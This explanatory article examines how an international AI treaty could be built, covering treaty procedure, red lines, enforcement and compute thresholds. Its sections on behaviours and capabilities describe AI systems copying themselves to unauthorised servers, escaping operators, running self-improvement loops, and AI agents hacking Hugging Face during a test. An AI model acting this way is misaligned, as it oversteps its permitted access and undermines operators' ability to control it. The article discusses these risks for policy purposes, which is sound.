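# Building a global AI treaty: the components of an international agreement and how they can be combined

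## What is an AI treaty, and what parts does it have?

An AI treaty is a written agreement between states, binding under international law, about how they and the companies on their territory develop or use artificial intelligence. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of European states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes it as the only binding international treaty on the subject. The convention covers the risks and impacts of AI systems broadly and contains no duty specific to general-purpose models, the kind behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most current proposals are for a stronger agreement that would limit or inspect the development of the most capable of these models. States have not concluded such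 a treaty, but there are now many designs for one.

The designs address a few main dangers. People could misuse advanced AI to mount cyberattacks or to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. AI systems could also malfunction, and in the worst case humans could lose control of them. Governments' suspicions about what others are building could lead to conflict. This is one reason why *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals made since 2023, favours inspections by an international body. Experts disagree about how likely or how near these dangers are, but the review notes that some think they could end in "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". Leaders of AI companies have issued warnings too, and *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues that these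 warnings demand urgent international legal efforts.

### Why national laws may not be enough

Scholefield and colleagues collect three reasons why researchers want more than national laws to address these dangers. First, the supply chain for AI hardware is global, so monitoring it requires countries to cooperate. Second, the harms cross borders. Third, and most important to the case for a treaty, competitive pressure between states could lead each of them to neglect safety.

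Two states whose companies lead the field may each think that the best outcome is for both to go slowly and the worst is to go slowly alone, because the other would then gain the economic and military advantage, and somebody would build the dangerous system anyway. Neither can see inside the other's data centres, so both race, although both would rather have stopped. Mutual doubt is enough to cause this, even if neither state is reckless. A bare promise does not remove the doubt, since a state that intended to cheat would make the same promise. A treaty can make each state's restraint conditional on the other's and give each a way of checking.

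Not everyone accepts the premise. A government that thinks the dangers are small, or that expects to win the race and keep control of what it wins, may prefer racing to joint restraint. For that government, there is no coordination problem to solve, and the treaty is only a burden. Much of the disagreement about AI treaties is probably about whether joint restraint is preferable to racing, and better drafting will not settle that.

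### How states make a treaty

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), itself a treaty, sets out the rules for making treaties. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), a practical guide for governments, explains how the stages of making one work.

Governments first negotiate a text and adopt it, which fixes the wording. The treaty then opens for signature. Signing most multilateral treaties (those between three or more states) signals that a state intends to join but does not yet make it a party. In the meantime, its only duty under the treaty is to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The state consents to the rest by ratifying, which means that its head of state, head of government or foreign minister signs a formal instrument and the state deposits it with the treaty's custodian, often the UN Secretary-General.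 The gap between signing and ratifying gives a government time to win approval at home and pass any laws it needs, and there is generally no deadline. A vote in a national parliament has no international effect until the state deposits the instrument. States that never signed can usually accede, which has the same effect as ratifying but takes a single step. A state may also attach a reservation, a statement that excludes or alters some provision for itself, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation would contradict the treaty's purpose.

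A treaty binds the states that ratify it only once it enters into force, and its text sets the condition for that. The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, needed sixty ratifications. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by every state listed in its annex, and it has never entered into force because several of them have not ratified it. An AI treaty that required only a set number of ratifications would take effect early, but possibly without the states where the leading companies are, in which case it would mostly bind countries with little AI development to restrict. Requiring ratification by a list of major powers would protect each of them from being restricted alone, but would also let any one of them block the treaty. Scholefield and colleagues think an AI safety treaty would have to include the United States and China to be effective.

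Negotiating a treaty and bringing it into force can take years. Negotiators held six sessions on the World Health Organization's tobacco convention between October 2000 and February 2003, according to the American Society of International Law's *World Health Organization's Framework Convention for Tobacco Control*. The World Health Assembly adopted the text that May, and it entered into force in February 2005, four years and four months after the first session began. Even so, the convention ranks among the most quickly ratified treaties in the history of the United Nations. For comparison, four years and four months before December 2026, OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT. Provisional application can partly address the delay by letting a state start to carry out a treaty before it enters into force, but the state can stop at any time unless the treaty provides otherwise.

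Changing a treaty can be nearly as slow as making one. The parties adopt an amendment, often by a two-thirds majority, and then each usually has to ratify it. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement, an amendment takes effect ninety days after three quarters of the parties have accepted it, and only for those that did. After a few amendments, different parties may be bound by different rules. This process suits AI poorly because the important numbers go out of date within a year or two, so AI proposals tend to have a regular meeting or a body of experts adjust them.

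Parties can also leave a treaty, either under its withdrawal clause or with the consent of all the other parties. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, a state must give at least twelve months' notice and show that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies it. Some treaties set shorter notice periods, such as the three months required to leave the first Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The notice period gives the other parties time to respond before the departing state's restraint ends. How much time they would need under an AI treaty depends on how quickly a state that left could pull ahead.

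### Political declarations and framework conventions

Many international documents on AI are not treaties. According to the United Nations handbook, a treaty must impose duties that are binding under international law, "as opposed to mere political commitments". Its title does not matter, so an exchange of letters or a memorandum of understanding can be a treaty. The UN Secretariat once declined to register a framework for an association of parliamentarians because it did not impose such duties. Registration matters because no party can invoke an unregistered treaty before the International Court of Justice or any other UN organ.

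The AI Principles of the OECD (2019), UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI (2021) and the code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima Process (2023) all belong on the political side of the line, which lawyers call soft law. A state that ignores them breaks no law. Soft law has serious defenders all the same. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who think a treaty infeasible in the near future, given geopolitical rivalry, the different approaches of the United States, China and the European Union, and the sheer labour of negotiating and ratifying. These researchers would build up non-binding agreements and shared norms, which could prepare the way for treaties later. Judging by the tobacco timetable they have a point about speed. But a political declaration does little for the two racing states, because it rests on exactly the trust that they lack. (A binding text without any means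 of checking would hardly do better.)

States that want a binding text can put everything into one treaty or split it between a framework convention and protocols. *Framework Conventions as a Regulatory Tool* (Matz-Lück, 2009) describes a framework convention as a treaty that sets out objectives, broad commitments and a general system of governance. Protocols, agreed at the same time or later, add detailed rules and specific targets. For example, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992 set the aim of stabilising greenhouse gases in the atmosphere and created a regular conference of its parties. The Kyoto Protocol followed five years later with emission targets for industrialised countries. Each protocol needs separate consent, so a state can join the convention without accepting a protocol's duties. The United States did this by joining the climate convention but never ratifying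 the Kyoto Protocol.

The word "framework" describes the content of such a treaty and does not reduce its legal force. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021), a primer written before the Council of Europe's convention, explains that framework conventions have the same status in international law as ordinary ones. They differ in how much discretion they leave to governments.

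The main advantage of this method is that states need not resolve every substantive issue in a single document, as *Protocols for the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (2000) noted shortly before the tobacco talks began. This seems to suit AI, where governments might agree on reporting accidents long before they agree on a ban. Scholefield and colleagues report that the legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas recommend a framework convention on AI for similar reasons, but see a risk that it will be too broad. They would therefore list the intended protocols at the start, with a timetable for negotiating each. Matz-Lück cautions that framework conventions and protocols are not inherently easier to negotiate or more flexible than other treaties, because the ordinary law of treaties governs them too. The method would most obviously fail if every state joined the framework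 but they never agreed on the demanding protocol.

### The technical terms

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of numbers, called its weights, rather than from instructions written by a programmer. In training, a computer sets the weights by running the model on data, measuring its errors, adjusting the weights slightly, and repeating this an enormous number of times. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write software. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model or train it further to remove its safety restrictions, so many proposals would require companies to guard the weights against theft. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability of its time, so last year's frontier model may no longer be one.

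Companies train and run large models on AI chips, specialised processors installed by the thousand in data centres. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Total compute is easy to confuse with the speed of a chip or data centre, which is measured in FLOP per second.

Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs very roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Ten thousand of them draw about 10 megawatts, by the figures in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper on verifying AI agreements. At full speed, they would together perform 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a little under twelve days. The EU's AI Act classes models trained with more than that amount as carrying systemic risk. A thousand of the same chips would get there in just under four months.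 Real training takes longer because chips never work at full speed throughout. An agreement could include a rule about total compute, which would apply to a model however slowly its developer trained it, a rule about speed, which would apply to a facility whatever it was doing, or both.

Compute is prominent in treaty proposals because it can be measured. Algorithms and data are easy to copy and hide, but chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. This makes compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", a phrase Scholefield and colleagues take from earlier research. The weakness of relying on compute is that as algorithms improve, developers need less of it to reach a given capability. A fixed compute threshold therefore misses more of the systems it was meant to cover unless it is lowered.

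### The parts of an agreement

Koopmanschap and Barten find three components in international AI agreements. Rules define what the parties commit to. An institution enforces the rules, resolves disputes and penalises violations. Technical mechanisms, such as chip tracking, on-site inspections and export controls, are the means of verifying and enforcing compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which several AI proposals draw on, has all three. Its central rule is the ban on chemical weapons, its institution is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, and its mechanisms include challenge inspections, which one party can demand when it suspects another of a violation.

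Enforcement appears under two of these headings, with a different meaning in each. An institution can find that a state has broken the rules and impose a penalty, though the state may not care. An export control on chips can prevent a violation by stopping a state from getting the chips it would need. Proposals also differ on who should be responsible for enforcement. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil that borrows from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties, would set up an international organisation whose tasks would include monitoring, enforcement and research. Scholefield and colleagues leave ultimate responsibility for enforcement with the states themselves, including any order to pause the development of a model.

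The three-part division comes from a paper about compliance, and it leaves out two things that other proposals include. One is information sharing, which helps the parties learn about the technology and its dangers, while verification helps them learn about each other. The parties can produce joint scientific assessments like the *International AI Safety Report*, whose January 2025 edition had contributions from 33 countries. They can also require companies to file incident reports when their systems cause harm. Scholefield and colleagues want these reports early for a political reason. The public and its governments may only react to harm that has already happened, so a record of incidents could build the support that a treaty needs. Some documents would serve both information sharing and verification, such as a state's declaration of its data centres, which informs the other parties and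 gives inspectors something to check.

The other addition is incentives to join. Reducing risk is the main reason for an agreement, but a country with no leading AI company may see little in it for itself, particularly if the rules would stop it from ever having one. Proposals therefore offer such countries a place in joint research, or a share of the technology and its benefits. Some also use trade restrictions. Scholefield and colleagues discuss a scheme by Robert Trager and others in which an international organisation would certify states that meet its standards. To stay certified, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. The reviewers think benefit-sharing and trade are more promising than joint research as reasons to join. But because exclusion from a small market does little harm, the trade scheme would put real pressure on other states only if the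 United States and China, or states of comparable weight in AI, had adopted it first.

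## What would the agreement forbid or require?

Inspectors need to know what counts as a breach before they can look for one, so the wording of the rules limits what the rest of an agreement can achieve. The proposed rules fall into five kinds.

| Kind of rule | Illustrative clause |
| --- | --- |
| Ban on a use | No party shall let an AI system decide to launch a nuclear weapon. |
| Ban on a model behaviour | Each party shall ensure that no AI system on its territory copies itself to another computer without its operator's permission. |
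| Ban on a capability | No party shall allow the release of a model that can substantially help a non-expert to make a biological weapon. |
| Ban on an activity | No party shall use AI systems, or let others use them, to develop more capable AI systems. |
| Positive duty | Each party shall require developers to test a frontier model, and to obtain a licence for it, before they release it. |

Campaigners and diplomats often call the bans "red lines". Four questions help to compare the rules: whether negotiators can define a rule precisely, whether anyone would notice a breach before it did harm, whether the rule would also stop harmless work, and whether a major power would accept it.

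### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines is a campaign run by two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, which launched it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines and have it in operation, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, as did the computer scientist Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Chinese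 developer Z.ai.

The campaign gives examples of red lines but endorses none of them, and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Its organisers held six workshops in five countries over about six months, and report that the same six subjects came up every time: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive hacking, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children. The workshops show agreement on subjects, but wording is much harder to agree on.

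The organisers hoped that by the end of 2026 the General Assembly would at least invite negotiations, or that a group of willing states would start them. With less than four weeks of the year left, governments had not reached the agreement the campaign demanded, though they had made some looser statements. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, reports that 22 countries led by Finland and Norway adopted a declaration in September that AI must stay under human control. The next day President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

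### Human control of nuclear weapons and military decisions

The United States and China have both accepted one red line on how AI is used. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, China had until then resisted declaring this publicly.

Negotiators can easily define the core of this rule because a launch is a single, recognisable event. It is harder to define what counts as a human decision, since a person with four minutes to approve a machine's recommendation arguably decides very little. The rule stops almost no harmless work. But outsiders cannot inspect a nuclear command system, so other states would learn of a breach only after a launch, if at all. The two governments probably agreed partly because neither had to give up anything it wanted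 or let in inspectors.

Their statements in 2026 were broader and vaguer. On 24 September, before a summit with Xi in Washington, Trump said that he wanted to leave "super intelligence", his term for AI, "exactly where it is", and that China felt the same. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he said, referring to the US Department of Justice (Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). In the Chinese account of the talks, by contrast, Xi spoke of jointly preventing the misuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). The two leaders agreed on a channel for discussing AI safety, but a few days later Trump said that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

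The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they both thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails". Asked what "minimum" meant, he said "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

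Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave two versions of a more specific result the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying, in the same sentence, that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The broader version would forbid a drone from choosing its own target, but the narrower one probably would not, since a single strike is hardly a major action.

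### Autonomous weapons

In the same week, diplomats in Geneva were arguing over drones of this kind. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines autonomous weapons in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. States have discussed them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a framework convention with five protocols on particular weapons.

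Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) explains that the UN and the ICRC want to prohibit only those autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects the operator cannot predict. This would seem to allow at least some defensive systems, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles. It is harder to define the required human role. A draft text from the Geneva talks, which ThePrint describes, relies on "context appropriate human judgment and control", and two armies could interpret that phrase very differently. Breaches would also be hard to detect, because a software update could let a drone act without waiting for approval and leave its appearance unchanged.

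The convention's 128 parties held their Seventh Review Conference from 16 to 21 November 2026. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument on autonomous weapons or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. The convention makes decisions by consensus, so either country could block one.

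*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft text changed over the final days. It began as a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and later an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the draft was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly still objected. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

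The conference therefore gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument. The parties will decide afterwards whether it will be binding. According to Jurist, the Swiss ambassador who presided defended this as a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules.

States that want a treaty can still write one elsewhere, without the countries that object. The Global Call for AI Red Lines cites the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 as proof that middle powers can do this. The example is weaker now that several European countries have withdrawn from the treaty because of threats from Russia. The approach also suits frontier AI less well than landmines, because so few countries host the leading developers.

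### Behaviours and capabilities

An agreement can ban people from using AI in certain ways, or it can ban certain behaviours by AI systems themselves. A government cannot simply promise to comply with a ban on behaviours, because a system might act against the wishes of everyone involved. It can only promise to make developers take precautions, such as testing a model in a sealed environment and keeping the means to shut it down.

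Self-copying is one of the easier behaviours to define, since the weights are either on an unauthorised computer or not. There will be disputes about permission, for example when an operator tells a model to keep a service running at all costs and the model copies itself to a spare server. But the rule would stop little useful work, and a major power has its own reasons to accept it, because a model that escapes its operator is a problem for the operator's government too.

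Breaches are hard to detect early. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can say with certainty how a model would act in situations unlike its training. A clean test result is therefore weak evidence of how the model will act elsewhere. Tests can also cause harm. Aguirre recounts that in the summer of 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test OpenAI was running.

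One way around this is to ban the ability instead of the act. The Global Call for AI Red Lines lists self-replication as a behaviour, but its example would prohibit systems "capable of replicating" themselves without human authorisation. This capability ban is much stricter, because a model that has never copied itself would break the rule if testers showed that it could.

The great advantage of a capability ban is that a test can reveal a breach before anyone is harmed. For biological weapons, testers could give two groups of non-experts the same practice task, let only one group use the model, and compare the results. Negotiators would still have to decide how large a difference counts as "substantial help" and whether the comparison group may use a search engine. They would also have to protect harmless work, since much of the knowledge that helps people make a dangerous virus also helps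 them make a vaccine.

A strict line could ban products already on sale. The campaign notes that in 2025 leading companies rated the biological risk of their newest models as medium to high. Companies have accepted a softer version, which allows a dangerous capability if there are adequate safeguards. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, they pledged to set thresholds for risks that would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". This version is easier for a major power to accept, but the dispute then becomes whether the safeguards work rather than what the model can do.

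Software flaws are a harder case, since a model that finds security holes in a hospital's software is equally useful to the hospital's engineers and to a criminal. Allowing the model to find flaws but not to exploit them does not help much, because defenders often need a working attack to prove that a flaw is real and that their repair works.

The campaign's example would draw a line where the discovery and exploitation of unknown flaws "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles". Whether a model crosses that line depends on the defenders as much as on the model, so a lawful model could become unlawful if engineers fell behind on repairs. No laboratory test could determine whether the model was lawful.

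The example also includes a more practical idea, a ban on "uncontrolled release". A developer could give the model to the maintainers of important software before anyone else. This would turn the capability ban into a rule about access, which inspectors could check. The United States and China would still struggle to agree on a list of trusted defenders, because states that protect their own networks also attack those of others. AsiaOne reports that Bessent argued in November that the lead of American laboratories was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A government that believes this will not give up its own models for finding software flaws.

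### Research and self-improvement

Bans on activities aim to prevent dangerous systems from being built. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, want to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Because better algorithms can make up for a cap on compute, their draft agreement would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The second kind might include work on training large models on ordinary consumer chips that nobody tracks.

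The phrase "towards superintelligence" is a problem because it describes where research leads, which researchers often do not know when they begin. A method for learning from fewer examples might improve a tool for diagnosing rare diseases and also bring superintelligence closer. Safety research has the same problem. For example, researchers developed training on human ratings of models' answers partly for safety, but it also helped make chatbots commercially useful.

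Negotiators could instead list forbidden research topics. A list is clearer, but it goes out of date, and a laboratory could evade it by renaming a project. Negotiators could also require permission for all research on a broad list of topics and let experts decide case by case. This would probably work best, but it would give those experts a great deal of power over ordinary computer science.

Breaches would be hard to detect under any of these definitions, because developing a new algorithm may take only a few people and a small experiment, whereas a large training run needs thousands of chips. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews with researchers and on whistleblowers, among other methods. These could expose a large programme, because many people would know about it, but a small group of loyal employees might well escape notice.

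"Self-improvement" needs its own definition. A ban on it would aim to prevent a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. Scher and colleagues think such a loop could lead to substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. But AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. A ban that counted this as self-improvement would shut those laboratories down, while one that exempted it might let the loop start through the exempted coding.

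A limit on the share of code that AI may write would be easy to state but nearly useless, because most of a laboratory's code has nothing to do with making models more capable, and a person could type out a model's suggestion for the few lines that matter.

The campaign's wording instead makes "explicit human authorization" the test. This would forbid a model from secretly retraining itself but allow a director to sign one form authorising a thousand AI agents to run experiments for a year, even though the loop could be just as fast. The campaign's wording addresses the fear of AI acting without permission, while the other wording addresses the fear of progress too rapid for anyone to control. To address the fear about speed, a treaty would need to limit how much of the research process runs without human work. For example, a clause could forbid AI systems to choose, run and build on training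 experiments without a person reviewing each round. These reviews would slow the loop and leave records for inspectors, although tired reviewers may approve everything. Ordinary coding help would remain legal.

Countries seem least likely to accept this kind of rule. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would mean giving up some beneficial AI and the American lead, and that the political will for it does not yet exist. Aguirre, who heads the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, wants every country to halt recursive self-improvement immediately. But automated research is one of the main ways for the leading companies and governments to stay ahead.

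### Testing and licensing

A positive duty requires developers to take specific actions without restricting the rest of their work. Negotiators can define it as a series of steps, such as submitting the model, running specified tests, and waiting for a certificate. A missing certificate is easy to detect. The burden on harmless work is mostly delay and expense, which fall hardest on small developers unless the rule exempts them.

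A duty that begins at release would not cover models that a company uses only internally, or accidents during testing, like the one at Hugging Face. Aguirre therefore asks for licences both before development and before release. The earlier licence is harder to grant sensibly because the model does not exist yet and cannot be tested, so an authority would have to judge the developer's plans and security instead.

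How strict the duty is depends on the standard a model must meet. If developers only have to run tests and publish the results, they can release a dangerous model as long as they report the results honestly. Aguirre would require companies to guarantee that their systems are controllable and safe. No frontier developer could honestly give that guarantee today, because people can predict so little about how a model will behave in new situations. A licence on those terms would therefore amount to a ban.

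Major powers are more likely to accept the weaker forms. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face called for common testing standards when they briefed the UN Security Council in September 2026. Companies have a commercial reason to want common standards, which let them test once and sell everywhere. But giving a foreign or international body the power to refuse a licence is hard to reconcile with Trump's rejection of any international scheme.

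### Are red lines too vague to enforce?

Critics can fault most of the phrases that governments have accepted so far as too vague. An inspector could not tell from "human control" or "minimum guardrails" what to look for. Vagueness also favours less scrupulous governments, which will go right up to an unclear line and claim not to have crossed it, while a cautious government will stop well short. If other parties then impose penalties, the accused state can call them political, with some justification.

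Supporters reply that a norm can come first and precision later, as happened with chemical weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 was a short text that banned their use in war but provided for no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which added detailed definitions and an inspectorate, entered into force in 1997. Its verification body has since overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles, according to the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The early norm gave later negotiators something to build on, but the process took 72 years, which is far too long for AI.

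The Biological Weapons Convention, which the campaign also cites as a success, shows the danger of a ban without inspections. It has been in force since 1975 and still has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme after joining it, and other states could not tell who was complying.

The reply is therefore strongest where nobody is much tempted to cheat. A plain promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches may be worth having even if no one defines it more precisely. With automated AI research, whoever exploits an ambiguous definition gains money and perhaps military advantage every month, so a laboratory has good reason to keep the definition open. A loose norm there would need a deadline for the precise version and a rule in case the talks fail, such as a temporary ban on a broad list of activities until the parties agree on a narrower one. The Geneva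 mandate on autonomous weapons has a two-year timetable but no such fallback, so states that prefer no rules will get what they want if the experts cannot agree by the end of 2028.

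## Which AI systems would the rules cover?

An agreement needs a test that separates the AI systems it covers from all the others, because few people want international inspectors to license systems such as spam filters. Most laws and treaty drafts use a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a duty or a ban applies. The developer adds up the arithmetic operations used to train a model and compares the total with the threshold.

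### Counting the compute

For a language model of the usual kind, a short formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (also called weights), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. In the forward pass, the computer multiplies by each weight and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. In the backward pass, it calculates how each weight should change to reduce the error, which takes about four more.

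Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, about the size of Meta's Llama 3 70B from 2024, therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The table compares this training run with the compute thresholds in two laws and in the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

| Line (FLOP) | Where | What applies above the line | The 6.3 × 10²⁴ run |
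| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²² | MIRI draft | Developers need approval, and authorities monitor the training | 630 times the line |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI draft | Nobody may train the model | 6.3 times the line |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents | 63% of the line |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | Duties to publish safety information and report critical incidents | 6.3% of the line |

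Training this model would be a serious breach of the MIRI draft, yet the model would fall below the threshold in both laws. Much of the gap exists because California's law requires only paperwork, while MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence. Scher and colleagues set their thresholds low because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and they think a threshold set too high would do far more harm than one set too low. Even so, their ban would have covered only fairly recent models. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

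The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, but a developer can argue that its model is less capable than that number suggests. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model if other evidence, such as test results, points to systemic risk. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model by compute alone, so lawmakers would have to amend it to cover smaller ones. The California Legislature acknowledged in the law that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier might pose catastrophic risks later, and left them to future legislation. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American and international rules, finds more agreement on what developers should do than on which developers and models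 to cover.

A treaty would also have to define N, because many recent models use only some of their parameters to process each token. DeepSeek-V3, the model on which DeepSeek-R1 is based, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if N counts only the active parameters and 6 × 10²⁵ if it counts all of them. The smaller figure is the right one, since inactive parameters involve no arithmetic, but if the treaty didn't specify this, the parties could disagree about the total by a factor of eighteen.

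### Why compute is attractive

A developer has to choose the size of the model and the data, and reserve the chips, before training starts. It therefore knows the total training compute fairly accurately before there is any model to test, when an authority can still refuse permission. The EU AI Act makes use of this by requiring a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the compute threshold.

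Compute is also less open to dispute than "human control" or "substantial help", because two inspectors with the same records should arrive at nearly the same total. Very large runs need thousands of scarce chips, so few organisations can cross a high threshold. An authority can therefore concentrate on those few and leave most universities and small companies alone.

But outsiders cannot easily count the compute themselves. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of the compute used for the company's Claude models had typically been too high. A government that relied on such estimates would wrongly accuse some developers, so it needs the developer's records or a way to check the chips.

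A sharp threshold also gives developers a reason to stop training just below it. The 70-billion-parameter model would stay under the EU's threshold with 23 trillion training tokens and cross it with 24 trillion, although no user could tell the two versions apart.

### Algorithmic efficiency

The more serious trouble is the steady improvement in algorithms, which erodes any fixed line. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. Old and new models are hard to compare, because the new ones get nearly everything right on old tests and the old ones get nearly everything wrong on new tests. The researchers therefore placed 179 models and 38 tests on one scale, on the assumption that

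score = σ(a × (capability of the model − difficulty of the test))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100% and a sets how steep the curve is for that test. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. With a common scale, one can compare how much compute models from different years needed for the same capability. The answer was that efficiency rises about sixfold a year.

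If this continues, then after two years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that once took 6 × 6 × 10²⁴ = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer could then stay within MIRI's upper limit and still match a model trained with more than three times the EU's threshold. The limit for training without oversight would also weaken. After a little more than two and a half years, 10²² FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ at the start, and anyone could train it without asking permission.

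The sixfold figure is rough and higher than earlier estimates. At threefold a year, the two-year gain would be ninefold instead of 36-fold. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot capture everything a model can do, which matters if a treaty is mainly about one ability, such as help with biological weapons.

The rate may also depend on the size of the run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If many improvements are like this, a low threshold such as MIRI's would erode more slowly than the sixfold figure implies, and the worked example overstates the problem.

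### What Kaplan's figures mean for the line at 10²⁶

Efficiency gains already seem to allow some frontier models to be trained with less compute than California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan wrote on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than that, and many with considerably less. He attributes most of the recent growth in capability to algorithmic progress.

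SB 53 counts the original training run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and is adjusted according to how well it does. Anthropic's figure includes these stages too, according to a clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The comparison is therefore fair, and most of the 2026 Claude models are not "frontier models" under SB 53.

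Anthropic may well still be subject to the law, because "most" allows for some larger models, and training a single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer. But the duties tied to a particular model, such as publishing a report before its release, would not apply to the smaller ones. A rival that kept every model below 10²⁶ would not be covered by the law at all, however capable its models were.

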